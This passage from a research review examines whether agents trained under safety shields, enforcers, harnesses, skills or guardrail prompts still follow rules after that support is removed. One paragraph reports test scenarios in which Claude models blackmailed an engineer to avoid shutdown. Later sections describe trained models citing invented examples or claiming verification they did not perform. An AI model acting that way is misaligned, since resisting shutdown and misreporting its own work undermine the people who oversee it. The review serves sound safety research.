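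| 2 | 4% | 59% | 90% | 62% | 42% | 57% |
| 3 | 1% | 52% | 85% | 53% | 36% | 47% |

Training greatly improved Qwen2.5, which could hardly use the written policy. Qwen3 could already use it, and after training it did slightly worse from memory than it had with the text. Performance fell most with added depth under imitation training, which failed almost completely at every depth when it used only 1,000 traces. With CAP-CPT and 1,000 traces, Qwen2.5 reached 36% at depth 3. This comparison somewhat overstates CAP-CPT's advantage, because CAP-CPT can also generate more than 100,000 practice cases for one policy.

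Qwen3 also did better when it learned from traces containing its own reasoning instead of reasoning supplied by the researchers. Its success rate at depth 3 rose from 47% to 58%, above the 53% it had achieved with the policy in the prompt. Training a capable model to imitate someone else's reasoning seems to reduce its ability somewhat.

Liu and colleagues also tried their method on a version of τ-bench without back-and-forth conversation. The success rate was 26.96% with the policy in the prompt and 28.70% when the model worked from memory, with prompts about a third shorter. If they used the 115 retail tasks, which would produce exactly these percentages, the gain is two tasks, so the benefit there is the shorter prompt.

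Dennis and colleagues found much less trouble with large procedures. Qwen3-8B, trained on conversations that follow a 55-step insurance flowchart, scored 4.47 out of 5 for carrying out the procedure correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.78 with the whole flowchart in its prompt and 4.42 when software gave it one step at a time. The trained model did about as well on a 14-step technical support procedure, scoring 4.50, while Sonnet scored 4.92 with the whole flowchart and 4.62 with one step at a time.

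The two studies measure different things, which probably explains most of the disagreement. A flowchart can have many steps without deeply nested conditions. Dennis and colleagues also scored conversations rather than database changes. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the training conversations, play the customers and judge the results. A second judge, GPT-4.1, gave similar scores, but a language model can miss errors that an exact test would catch. In one sample conversation, the judge gave the trained travel agent 5 out of 5 for carrying out the procedure, even though the agent recommended visiting Japan in late May or early June for the Gion Festival, which takes place in July.

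Dennis and colleagues compared training with runtime guidance on travel booking, using Qwen2.5-3B for both. The trained model scored 4.11 for carrying out the procedure, against 3.93 for the untrained model with software guiding each step. But the trained model failed slightly more often, in 11 of 200 conversations compared with 9. The lower failure rates that Dennis and colleagues emphasize, such as 5.5% against 24% on travel booking, come from comparing the trained model with a guided version of Claude. Cost is a stronger argument for training, since they estimate that the trained models cost 128 to 462 times less per conversation than Claude with the flowchart in its prompt, after a one-time expense of $50 to $80.

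### When the policy changes

A model trained to memorize one policy can lose the ability to follow another. Liu and colleagues gave their trained Qwen3 models a completely new policy in the prompt. Qwen3 had succeeded on 53% of tasks at this depth before training, but it succeeded on only 0% to 2% after imitation training and 5% to 8% with CAP-CPT. When the prompt changed only parts of the memorized policy, imitation-trained models scored 0%, and those with CAP-CPT scored at most 25%.

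A developer might not notice the problem in advance. On IFEval, a general test of instruction following, the trained models scored about the same as the original. They also kept improving on the memorized policy as training continued, while they got worse at answering questions about it. With CAP-CPT, the score on these questions fell from 59 out of 100 after 1,000 traces to 13 after 30,000. Liu and colleagues think imitation hard-codes solutions to the tasks instead of teaching the model to understand the rules.

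If the shop starts requiring approval for refunds above $500, adding a sentence to the prompt is therefore unlikely to work reliably with this kind of model. Retraining is safer, and Dennis and colleagues argue that it is quick enough to be routine. Their estimate of 30 to 50 minutes assumes eight top-end processors, while a single older one takes three to four hours. The estimate also includes only 50 test conversations. Even if all 50 went well, the true failure rate could still be about 6%, which is high for a procedure that pays out money. Until retraining is finished, the shop would also need a way to stop the old model from using outdated rules, such as an enforcer with the new rule.

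Training on many procedures, as Elkoussy and Perez did, may avoid this loss because the model always has to read the prompt. They did not test whether their model still follows a procedure after someone changes one of its steps. Liu and colleagues suggest adding examples of changed policies to the training data, but have not tried it.

### Teaching the reasons for a rule

None of these experiments teaches the model why a rule exists. The rules in AgentLTL's arithmetic tasks have no underlying reason, but the shop checks identity to keep money from going to impostors. An agent that understood this might also check identity before granting store credit, even if its instructions mentioned only refunds.

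Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this idea from a different problem, which was to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar situations, but its average rate of misbehavior across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

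Another set of training examples resembled the tests even less. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, without using tools or being in any danger itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehavior to about 1%, matching the effect of 85 million tokens of test-like situations with explanations. It also gave better results on a separate, broader audit of the model's behavior, which matters more because it shows that the improvement went beyond the original tests.

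The training's success depended heavily on the quality of the explanations. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely lower than with no training. This suggests that the benefit came from the content of the advice, not just from practice with a wider range of conversations.

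It is uncertain how far this applies to procedures. A model can apply principles such as honesty and respect for oversight in many situations, but it cannot work out from any principle that it must log a case before finishing rather than the next morning. Explanations would probably help most with rules that protect against an obvious harm. To test this directly, researchers could train one model on compliant traces and another on the same traces with reasons added, then compare them on an unseen procedure that carries the same risk.

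Later evidence on whether such training generalizes is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote on behalf of an Anthropic team that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both can be right, because Chen and colleagues tested for known failures in new settings, whereas a company that shapes a model's character hopes to prevent failures that nobody has listed. Similarly, for an agent trained on refunds, generalizing to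 a new customer is easier than generalizing to a job with different risks.

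## Reinforcement learning experiments that remove the safety shield

Elkoussy and Perez trained their model without an enforcer, so their experiment cannot show what happens when one is removed. Reinforcement learning researchers have tested this since at least 2020, using small neural networks that play simple games or cross grids. These agents start with no prior training and cannot read rules, so the size of an effect may not carry over to language models. The tests are better evidence of what an agent learns when an enforcer blocks its bad choices.

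### Blocking before or after the choice

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from safety rules in temporal logic and a rough model of how the environment can respond. The model lets the shield act early. In one example, a 100-liter water tank has a valve that must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each change. Up to 2 liters flow in per second, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters.

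A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) note in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that post-posed shields work with any learning algorithm, but that their corrections can bias what the agent learns. Most enforcers for language models act after the model has chosen, although Agent-C comes close to preemptive shielding when it backs up within a partly written tool call.

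With a post-posed shield, the developer has to decide what reward the agent gets when the shield replaces its choice. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The developer can penalize the unsafe choice, which teaches the agent that it is unsafe without the agent ever carrying it out, but doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will avoid it. Alternatively, the developer can give the agent the reward for the safe substitute. Unsafe choices may then become part of the agent's best strategy, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases, but they did not test what happens without it.

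### A two-action illustration

As an illustration, suppose an agent makes a single decision between an unsafe action U and a safe action S. It chooses U with probability p, the shield replaces U with S, and both choices earn a reward of r. The expected reward is

p·r + (1 − p)·r = r

Since the result does not depend on p, training does not push p up or down. If p is 0.3 when someone removes the shield, the agent will break the rule in 30% of its decisions.

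Now suppose each blocked attempt costs a penalty c, so the expected reward is r − c·p. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and a softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to U's logit is

−c·p(1 − p)

The gradient is negative, so training lowers p. But the effect weakens as p falls, because an agent that seldom tries U is seldom penalized. With c = 1, the gradient is −0.25 at p = 0.5 and about −0.01 at p = 0.01. Once p is small, halving it again takes roughly as many training steps as the agent has already had, so p never reaches zero.

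The same thing can happen to a refund agent trained with GRPO. If the harness inserts a missing identity check and the reward depends only on the repaired trace, an attempt that skipped the check scores the same as one that included it. Training then does not reinforce making the check.

### Masks on invalid moves

A preemptive shield works like an action mask, which sets the probability of certain actions to zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows that the gradient for a masked action's logit is also zero. The agent learns which of the permitted actions work best but gets no direct information about the others.

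In one experiment, agents learned to gather resources in a small strategy game while a mask kept them from selecting units they could not control. The researchers then removed the mask. With it, the agents had scored 40 on all four map sizes. Without it, the same agents scored 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next and about 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, they made about 150 invalid selections per game of at most 200 steps.

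The agents trained with a mask still retained some skill without it. Agents trained with penalties for invalid moves instead scored at most 1 on the three larger maps, although the best of them reached 40 on the smallest. Training with a mask raises the logits of good permitted actions, which probably makes masked actions less likely even though nothing discourages them directly. An invalid move only wastes time in this game, so the test provides little evidence about dangerous actions.

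A more recent test found a much larger drop. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and masked actions that were impossible or catastrophic. The strongest type of network scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. A network trained without a mask scored 43.9. The drop may be partly an artifact. The paper lists the −0.9 among scores for agents using predicted masks, but these agents had no trained predictor, and an untrained one could have blocked good actions.

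To fix this, Zabounidis and colleagues train the network, while the true mask is still on, to predict which actions are valid. At test time, these predictions replace the mask. The agent then scored 43.2, about the same as the one trained without a mask. It still depends on a filter, though one the network has learned, and training that filter requires correct labels for every action.

The paper also finds that discouraging an action where it is invalid makes it less likely where it is needed, because the network uses the same weights in both situations. Going down a staircase, for example, is impossible in most places but necessary in a few. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability of the action in a place the agent has not yet reached is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K grows with each update that discourages the action. In Craftax, this probability fell from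 about 2% to less than 0.01% early in training. Similarly, an agent penalized for issuing refunds too early might become less likely to issue them even when they are due.

### Snake with and without a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) contains the clearest test of removing a safety shield. The test uses a game in which two snakes compete to eat all the apples of their own color, and a snake can also win by cutting the other off. The agent controls one snake and picks a corridor at each crossing. For each corridor, the shield calculates the risk of a collision over the next several moves, assuming the agent plays as safely as possible after choosing it. The shield blocks corridors whose risk is above a chosen threshold. If every corridor is too risky, it allows the safest.

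Könighofer and colleagues trained four versions of an agent that was rewarded more for winning than for eating apples, which encouraged it to take risks near its opponent. One version had no shield, and another had a shield that blocked any action with a risk above 1%. The other two had what the paper calls informed shields, which also gave the agent a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. One informed shield blocked actions with a risk above 1%, and the other blocked only those with a risk above 50%. After 270,000 training steps, each version played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

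| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Shield at 1%, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Shield at 1%, with penalty | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Shield at 50%, with penalty | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, and none lost through a collision. When tested without it, the agent trained under the plain shield won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without a shield. Both trained for equally long, so the difference comes from training with the shield. A developer who tested only with the shield on would have missed it.

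These agents learn by estimating the value of each action, a method called Q-learning. The plain shield prevents the agent from trying a dangerous corridor, so its estimate for that corridor never includes the penalty for a crash. The corridor may therefore look attractive once the shield is gone.

Penalties recovered less than half of the lost wins. The fading gradient in the two-action example cannot explain the remaining losses, because the informed shields penalized every blocked action whether or not the agent had chosen it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. It applies when the agent enters a corridor that might lead to a collision, while an unshielded agent is penalized at the collision itself. The earlier penalty may make the connection between the action and the danger harder to learn. Another possible reason is that shielded agents rarely experience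 the situations that follow a risky move, so they have had little practice recovering if they make one without the shield.

The shield's strictness also seems to matter. In a separate experiment with a more cautious agent, penalties from the 1% shield clearly reduced collisions after the shield was removed, but penalties from the 50% shield did not. The looser shield gave no warning about a corridor with a 30% risk, for example. Even so, the agent trained without any shield had the fewest collisions.

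### Training that continues after the shield goes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favorable result. The researchers used six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, such as crossing a maze of traps or escaping a faster robot. They kept the shield on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Under gradual removal, a growing share of unsafe actions went through and earned the usual penalty.

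The table shows the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one per episode.

| Shield during training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on, including afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| Removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Both groups of agents that lost the shield ended up safer than those that never had one, and earned higher rewards. Carr and colleagues say that agents "remain safe" after initial training with a shield, but this describes only gradual removal well. After sudden removal, all 1,867 violations occurred in the last 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47%. The unshielded agents' rate over the same episodes was at least 54%, a minimum that assumes they broke the rules in every one of their first 1,000 episodes. The agents that lost the shield suddenly had therefore learned little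 from 1,000 shielded episodes about avoiding danger without it. Gradual removal led to only 27 violations, partly because the shield was still blocking some unsafe actions.

The main difference from Snake is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the shield was removed, and crashes then reduced their reward. In Snake, Könighofer and colleagues tested agents that could no longer learn. The Snake result is therefore a better guide to what happens if a shop switches off its enforcer and leaves the model unchanged, while the grid result is more useful for judging whether shielded practice is a good first stage of training.

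The tasks also differ in how easily an agent finds any reward. In Snake, the agent gets a reward for each apple, and the unshielded agent learned to play well. In the grid tasks, nearly all the reward comes from reaching a goal. An agent moving at random in the escape task reaches the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. In the maze, a random agent crashes after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it survives and reaches the goal after about 47. The shield therefore gave agents in the grid tasks successes to learn from, and they kept some of the resulting skill after it was removed. The unshielded agents in these tasks were also easier to outperform than the one in Snake, because they often failed to learn the task at all.

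The studies also report different outcomes. The main table in the snake study counts wins, including games decided by who eats faster, while the table in the grid study counts only violations. The results would be easier to connect if Könighofer and colleagues had continued training their shielded snakes after removing the shield, or if Carr and colleagues had stopped training at episode 1,000 and tested their agents without it. Researchers have since tried gradual removal with language agents.

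### Penalties that work and shields that stay on

Penalties for blocked actions can work better than they did in Snake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) describes a method that intervenes based on an estimate of how much worse an action is than an alternative, and penalizes the agent for each intervention. Its analysis provides safety guarantees both during training and after deployment, but the agent performs worse if the best strategy would often trigger the shield. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes methods in which the penalty grows with the size of the correction, so refunding $95 instead of $80 would incur a smaller penalty than refunding $800.

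Many researchers avoid the withdrawal problem by keeping the shield on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) finds that training under a shield does not lower an agent's eventual performance if the shield is permissive enough. According to *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), a shield's interventions can be more harmful if it is added only after training, because the agent may already have learned a strategy that conflicts with it.

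The Snake experiments give mixed evidence on this. In an earlier experiment with a simpler learning agent, Könighofer and colleagues kept the shield on during testing. The agent trained with the shield won 96 of 100 games, and the agent trained without it won 54. The more capable agents in the table above did not show this advantage.

Some systems store what they learn from mistakes only in the shield, so removing it would lose that knowledge. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, record each catastrophic mistake in a table that blocks every agent in the group from repeating it. The table protects new agents immediately, but only while it remains in place.

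### From snakes to refund agents

A language model starts with large advantages over these agents. It can read "verify identity before issuing a refund" and may follow the rule most of the time before any training, in which case p is low from the start. When an enforcer blocks an action and explains why, the model can use that explanation for the rest of the task. The rule is also far simpler than the Snake shield's search through both snakes' possible moves. A language model could therefore probably learn to make an enforcer's decisions itself more easily than the Snake results suggest.

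Long tasks also make learning harder because GRPO usually gives a single reward for a whole trace, whereas the Snake penalty applied to one particular action. If the refund agent loses reward for one blocked call among ten good ones, training discourages all eleven to some extent. Training needs many attempts to isolate the call that caused the penalty.

The enforcer's design also affects the penalty. If the reward favors short runs, as Liu's does, an enforcer that refuses a call and makes the agent try again adds a small penalty. An enforcer that supplies the missing step itself, like STAR-Guard, adds none. Developers may therefore penalize blocked calls without meaning to, or fail to penalize them when they intended to.

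A shop can estimate p before it removes the enforcer by measuring how often the enforcer blocks a premature refund. In the two-action example, this frequency equals the violation rate to expect after removal. In a longer task it could be too low, because the enforcer stops the agent at its first mistake and any mistakes that would have followed aren't counted.

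## Language agents tested after their runtime support is removed

No published study seems to have trained a language agent while an enforcer blocked its tool calls, then switched the enforcer off and counted the rules the agent broke. This would be the most direct withdrawal test. Elkoussy and Perez had everything needed to run it, but they only blocked calls from models they had not trained.

The nearest evidence comes from researchers who trained language models with other kinds of support (workflow software, written advice or safety instructions) and then removed it. Most of this support guided the model's next step instead of blocking tool calls, and most of the tests measured how well the model did its task, so the results are only indirect evidence about rule-breaking.

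### Four levels of support

*Harness Annealing* (Yang, Chai and Wen, 2026) reports the most thorough of these experiments. Its agents answer questions about a code repository, which they can search and read but not change. The harness has four levels, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What the harness adds | What the model must decide for itself without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search and reading tools, with safeguards and a token budget | (never removed) |
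| State | Recent history, a record of progress, detection of repeated actions | What it has already found, and whether it is going in circles |
| Workflow | A fixed order of phases: locate, read, connect, answer | When to move from searching to answering |
| Verification | Checks on the draft answer and up to two more searches | Whether the evidence supports the answer |

Because the verifier can reject a draft that is short, hedged or unsupported by evidence, it is the part of the harness most like an enforcer that blocks the refund agent from finishing. The safeguards on individual tools stayed on throughout, so the experiment never removed a check that blocks tool calls.

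GPT-5.5 generated the training data by answering 464 questions three times at each level, and 5,007 usable traces remained after filtering. Two smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B, learned by imitating these traces. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers against a reference, giving up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. It received only the agent's final answer, so an agent could ignore the workflow and still score well.

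Yang and colleagues compared two ways of training a student model on a teacher's trace. In plain training, the student learns to reproduce everything the teacher wrote, with the harness's messages as input. If the verifier rejects a draft and the teacher searches again, the student learns to search after a rejection but gets no practice at recognizing a weak draft by itself. Decision-level training splits the trace at each decision and adds a short written judgment, such as "evidence is still missing." Fixed rules generate these judgments from the recorded interaction, and the student learns to write the judgment before acting.

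The table shows the 9B model's scores on the 720 questions of a benchmark called SWE-QA.

| Training | Tools only | With state | With workflow | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.93 | 62.92 | 67.28 | 66.79 |
| Plain, full-harness traces | 16.51 | 60.21 | 61.28 | 62.19 |
| Plain, tools-only traces | 32.45 | 65.83 | 62.29 | 59.65 |
| Decision-level, full-harness traces | 71.99 | 75.94 | 77.47 | 75.70 |
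| Decision-level, tools-only traces | 72.48 | 75.18 | 75.78 | 72.91 |
| Annealing, first stage | 77.41 | 77.15 | 75.10 | 75.66 |
| Annealing, second stage | 77.00 | 76.62 | 76.43 | 76.45 |
| Annealing, third stage | 76.30 | 75.12 | 74.43 | 74.16 |

With the full harness on, plain training on full-harness traces looks slightly harmful, at 62.19 against 66.79 for the untrained model. With tools alone, the same training lowered the score much more, from 59.93 to 16.51. The 35B model's score also fell, from 78.14 to 24.58. Game-playing agents can also do much worse when their runtime support is removed. In one small maze, agents that Zabounidis and colleagues trained with action masks scored 0.9 to 1.0 with the masks and 0.1 to 0.3 without them.

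Plain training itself probably caused much of the 9B model's drop in score. Plain training on tools-only traces, which contain no guidance for the model to depend on, also lowered the score to 32.45. Dependence on the harness could account for the remaining gap between 32.45 and 16.51. Both plainly trained versions recovered to about their normal level once the state layer was restored. That layer detects repeated actions, so the models may have been repeating actions without it, though this is a guess from the scores.

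Decision-level training avoided the collapse at the tools-only level, but the experiment can't show that the written judgments alone were responsible, because the two methods also differ in how many tokens the model trained on and how many updates it received.

### Training with less and less support

Annealing takes the model that received decision-level training on full-harness traces and trains it further in three stages. The first adds traces recorded without verification, the second adds traces without the workflow, and the third adds traces with tools only. Each stage also repeats some earlier material so that the model does not forget it. In the first two stages, some examples keep the teacher's response but omit the harness's instructions from the input.

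The tools-only score rose from 71.99 to 77.41 after the first stage, then fell slightly. The second-stage model's scores varied least across the four levels, by 0.57 compared with 5.48 before annealing, and restoring the harness no longer improved them.

It is less clear whether the model needed the harness traces to get there. Decision-level training on tools-only traces scored 72.48 with tools alone, slightly above the 71.99 from full-harness traces. On a second benchmark, SWE-QA-Pro, it scored 77.52, almost level with the best annealed model's 77.73. The annealed models also had more training. Yang and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed, so differences of about a point mean little. The results most safely suggest that explicitly training a model to make the harness's decisions works much better than relying on it to learn them indirectly, and that the order of the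 stages may also help.

Before any training, the larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, scored higher on SWE-QA with tools alone (78.14) than with the full harness (76.23). Its tools-only score after second-stage annealing was 0.40 points higher on SWE-QA and 1.36 points higher on SWE-QA-Pro than before annealing. Strong models may gain little from training with a harness of this kind.

### Knowing when to stop

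In a separate probe, Yang and colleagues took 395 decision points from recorded runs, kept the history fixed and removed the harness's instructions from the prompt. The 9B model then predicted whether the next step was another tool call or the final answer. They scored the predictions with F1, averaged over the two choices.

Removing all the instructions lowered the score from 95.7 to 64.4 before annealing, but only from 94.0 to 87.8 after all three stages. Even with no instructions, the model picked the right tool about 96% of the time before annealing and 97% after. It had evidently relied on the harness more for when to stop than for which tool to use. This matters for procedures because an agent can break one by stopping too early, as the refund agent does with the logging rule. However, in the probe, the model saw the teacher's reasoning before each action, so the results do not show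 whether it would have reasoned that way by itself.

A model can also get better at stopping without getting better at checking. In one example, two models ran without the workflow layer and made 20 tool calls each. The model without annealing kept repeating an unproductive search, while the annealed model changed its approach and gave an answer. But it based that answer on a function in another file and never checked the function of the same name that the program used.

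Yang and colleagues also tested the 9B models on 97 banking tasks from τ³-bench, a successor to τ²-bench. An intermediate stage of annealing did best, modestly ahead of plain training, which is mild evidence that the training transfers to work more like the shop's. However, all the models used the same banking harness, so the test did not involve removing support.

### Traces that mention the harness

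A trace recorded under a harness can contain reasoning that makes no sense outside that harness. *EvoIn* (Dou, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "according to the instructions, I should first retrieve the database" when the deployed harness contains no such instruction. A student model trained on this trace learns to follow an instruction that it won't receive when deployed.

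The method starts with a simple harness and has Claude Opus 4.7 propose improvements to its procedures over ten rounds. Qwen3.5-35B then works under the best version, and the researchers keep its fully correct runs. A third model rewrites each trace so the reasoning stands on its own, and software replays the tool calls under the original harness to check that they still work. The researchers then train Qwen3.5-35B on 12,035 rewritten traces and test it under the original harness.

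Training on the rewritten traces raised the pass rate by 9.2 points on six long-document benchmarks absent from training. A model trained on the unrewritten traces showed almost none of that gain. It cited instructions and tools that did not exist, and it ran out of turns on 19.4% of the questions, compared with 6.1% for the model trained on rewritten traces. The gain on familiar tasks was 10.9 points, but that result is less trustworthy than the one on unfamiliar tasks because Dou and colleagues had used the same test questions to choose the best harness.

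The same problem could arise with an enforcer. Suppose the refund agent writes in a training trace, "the system rejected my refund, so I will verify the customer". Once the enforcer is removed, the agent gets no rejection and so has no reason to verify anyone. If the agent instead writes "this customer's identity is not confirmed yet", it can find the reason in the case itself. A developer could test this with a small experiment that trains two models on the same blocked runs, with the reasoning rewritten for only one of them. Rewriting would not have prevented all of the collapse that Yang and colleagues saw, because their tools-only traces had no harness instructions to mention.

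### When restoring the harness makes things worse

*Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) trains a model to match a copy of itself that has the harness's help. The model first answers a question alone. A frozen copy of the original model then receives the same question plus the harness's output, and assigns probabilities for each next token in that answer. Training moves the unaided model's probabilities toward the copy's.

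One of the harnesses classifies legal cases and chemical reactions. It finds similar labeled examples, has the model draft a label, finds examples for and against that label, and then prompts the model for a final decision. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Harness at test | Criminal charges (F1) | Chemical reactions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 55.29 | 30.07 |
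| None | On | 60.22 | 79.02 |
| GRPO | Off | 62.44 | 90.01 |
| Learning from the harness | Off | 69.51 | 90.81 |
| Learning from the harness | On | 68.41 | 83.62 |

These scores cover all four combinations of support and training, although the support advises the model rather than enforcing rules. The harness helped the untrained model a great deal but lowered the trained model's score, by 7.19 points on chemical reactions. On competition mathematics, where the harness makes a plan before solving the problem, restoring it made almost no difference (69.13 against 69.50). GRPO reached 90.01 on chemical reactions without the harness, so the harness added very little to training there. It seems to have added more on the legal task. Zhao and colleagues report each method's best score during training, which somewhat inflates all the results.

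In one legal case, the harness made the result worse because the similar examples it found mostly involved an obvious but wrong charge. Advice from an enforcer could mislead a well-trained agent in the same way. An enforcer that only blocks forbidden calls would mislead the agent only if its rules were wrong.

GPT-4o judged samples of 40 legal and 40 chemistry answers that the model gave late in training, with the harness off. It found that 97.5% of the legal answers and 90% of the chemistry answers cited a specific past example as evidence, although the model had been given no examples. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the form of the harness's reasoning but not the stored cases. The model may have invented some of the examples it cited.

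This may not matter much for a classifier that gets the right label, but a refund agent that learned the same way might write that it has verified the customer without calling verify_identity. Zhao and colleagues point out that training can build habits of reasoning into a model's weights but can't give it live access to outside information. The agent can learn when to check a customer's identity, but it still has to call the tool to get the result.

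### Taking away written skills

Other researchers train agents with skills, which are short written procedures that software adds to the prompt. A skill for the refund agent might require it to look up the order, confirm the customer's identity and only then pay. Some methods keep the skills after training, and others remove them.

*SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) each compare a training method designed for the later removal of runtime support with methods that were not. Both use ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The table shows success rates, and its last column is for ordinary GRPO that never used skills.

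| Benchmark and model size | Method | Skills on | Skills off | GRPO without skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | SkillRL | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.9% |
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | PATS | 79.1% | 80.7% | 67.9% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | SkillRL | 91.4% | 84.8% | 71.7% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | PATS | 90.0% | 89.3% | 71.7% |
| ALFWorld, 8B | Evolving-RL | 74.8% | 77.0% | 85.6% |
| ALFWorld, 8B | SkillScaffold | – | 94.8% | 85.6% |
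| WebShop, 8B | Evolving-RL | 41.8% | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| WebShop, 8B | SkillScaffold | – | 45.1% | 36.5% |

Removing skills sometimes left an agent worse off than one that had never had them, as happened to the 1.5B SkillRL model on ALFWorld and to Evolving-RL on WebShop. But the 7B SkillRL model lost some of its success without skills and still stayed well ahead of GRPO, and Evolving-RL did slightly better on ALFWorld without its skills. SkillRL's results also vary a lot between runs. Its 1.5B model did better on WebShop without skills (41.8%) than with them (29.1%), but the standard deviations were 13 and 23 points.

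SkillScaffold mixes supported and unsupported practice. For each task, the agent first makes four attempts without a skill. The same model then writes four candidate skills based on those attempts, and the software scores each candidate without running the agent again. For a recorded attempt τ, let d(s, τ) be the change in the average log-probability of the agent's tokens when skill s is in the prompt. If some attempts succeeded and others failed, the score is

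U(s) = ½ (mean of d over successes) − ½ (mean of d over failures)

A good skill therefore makes the successful attempts look more likely and the failed ones less likely. The score used on WebShop is simpler and is based on one successful attempt. If the best candidate skill has a positive score, the agent receives it for four more attempts. Otherwise, the agent makes those four attempts without help. All eight attempts go into one GRPO group.

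Always using the best candidate, even when its score was not positive, cut ALFWorld success from 94.8% to 85.8%, below the 90.3% from training in which the agent never saw the skills. Help was useful on tasks the agent was failing but seems to have done harm when the agent did not need it. The unsupported attempts probably matter too, because they let the agent practice regularly under the conditions it will face later. Carr and colleagues' agents had similar practice in the grid tasks when the shield was removed gradually.

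PATS adjusts the skills to how often the agent succeeds. It adds concrete advice for tasks the agent rarely completes, revises the advice as the agent improves, and shortens it when the agent succeeds reliably. With its skills removed, PATS reached 80.7% on ALFWorld. The fairest comparison is a 1.5B model that had the same preparatory training but no skills during reinforcement learning, which reached 73.6%. The advice therefore produced a gain of about 7 points, averaged over three runs, that remained after the advice was removed.

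Zhong and colleagues also tested their method on τ²-bench, where the agent must follow a company's policy. With no skills at test time, the agent trained with their method succeeded on 63.4% of tasks, compared with 60.0% for GRPO. It beat GRPO on telecom tasks (83.3% versus 77.0%) and retail tasks (60.8% versus 57.2%), but showed almost no gain on airline tasks. This result is the closest to the shop's situation, but the benchmark scores only task success, so some of the counted successes could be corrupt.

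A further test of internalization tracked training tasks that skills had helped with early on. Success without skills later rose by 16.6 points on the τ²-bench tasks and by 65 points on a set of simulated science experiments. But the agent had trained on those same tasks in the meantime and would probably have improved anyway.

### Safety instructions present in training and absent at test

An instruction that forbids something is the support closest in purpose to an enforcer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained the chat model VibeThinker-3B with such an instruction in the prompt and tested it with the instruction removed. The instruction, which they call a guardrail, was to assess each request, refuse harmful ones and help with the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses.

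They compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and shifts the original toward the noise that earned higher scores. Their own version, ESPG, also pulls the weights back toward their starting values:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αĝₜ − αλ(θₜ − θ₀)

Here θ stands for the weights, ĝ for the direction suggested by the scores, α for the step size and λ for the strength of the pull. Plain evolution strategies set λ to 0, while ESPG used 10.

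The test without the guardrail used 200 harmful requests, with eight responses to each. The untrained model gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time, and the model trained with GRPO did so almost as often, at 15.2%. The rate was 13.8% after training with plain evolution strategies, a drop that could be due to chance, and 9.9% after training with ESPG.

Latif and colleagues note that the rewards their models earned with the guardrail on did not match the results without it, so developers need a separate test under the conditions of actual use. The guardrail may already have made most responses safe during training, in which case a high reward is weak evidence that the weights themselves produce safe behavior. The model may also have learned to behave well only when the guardrail is present.

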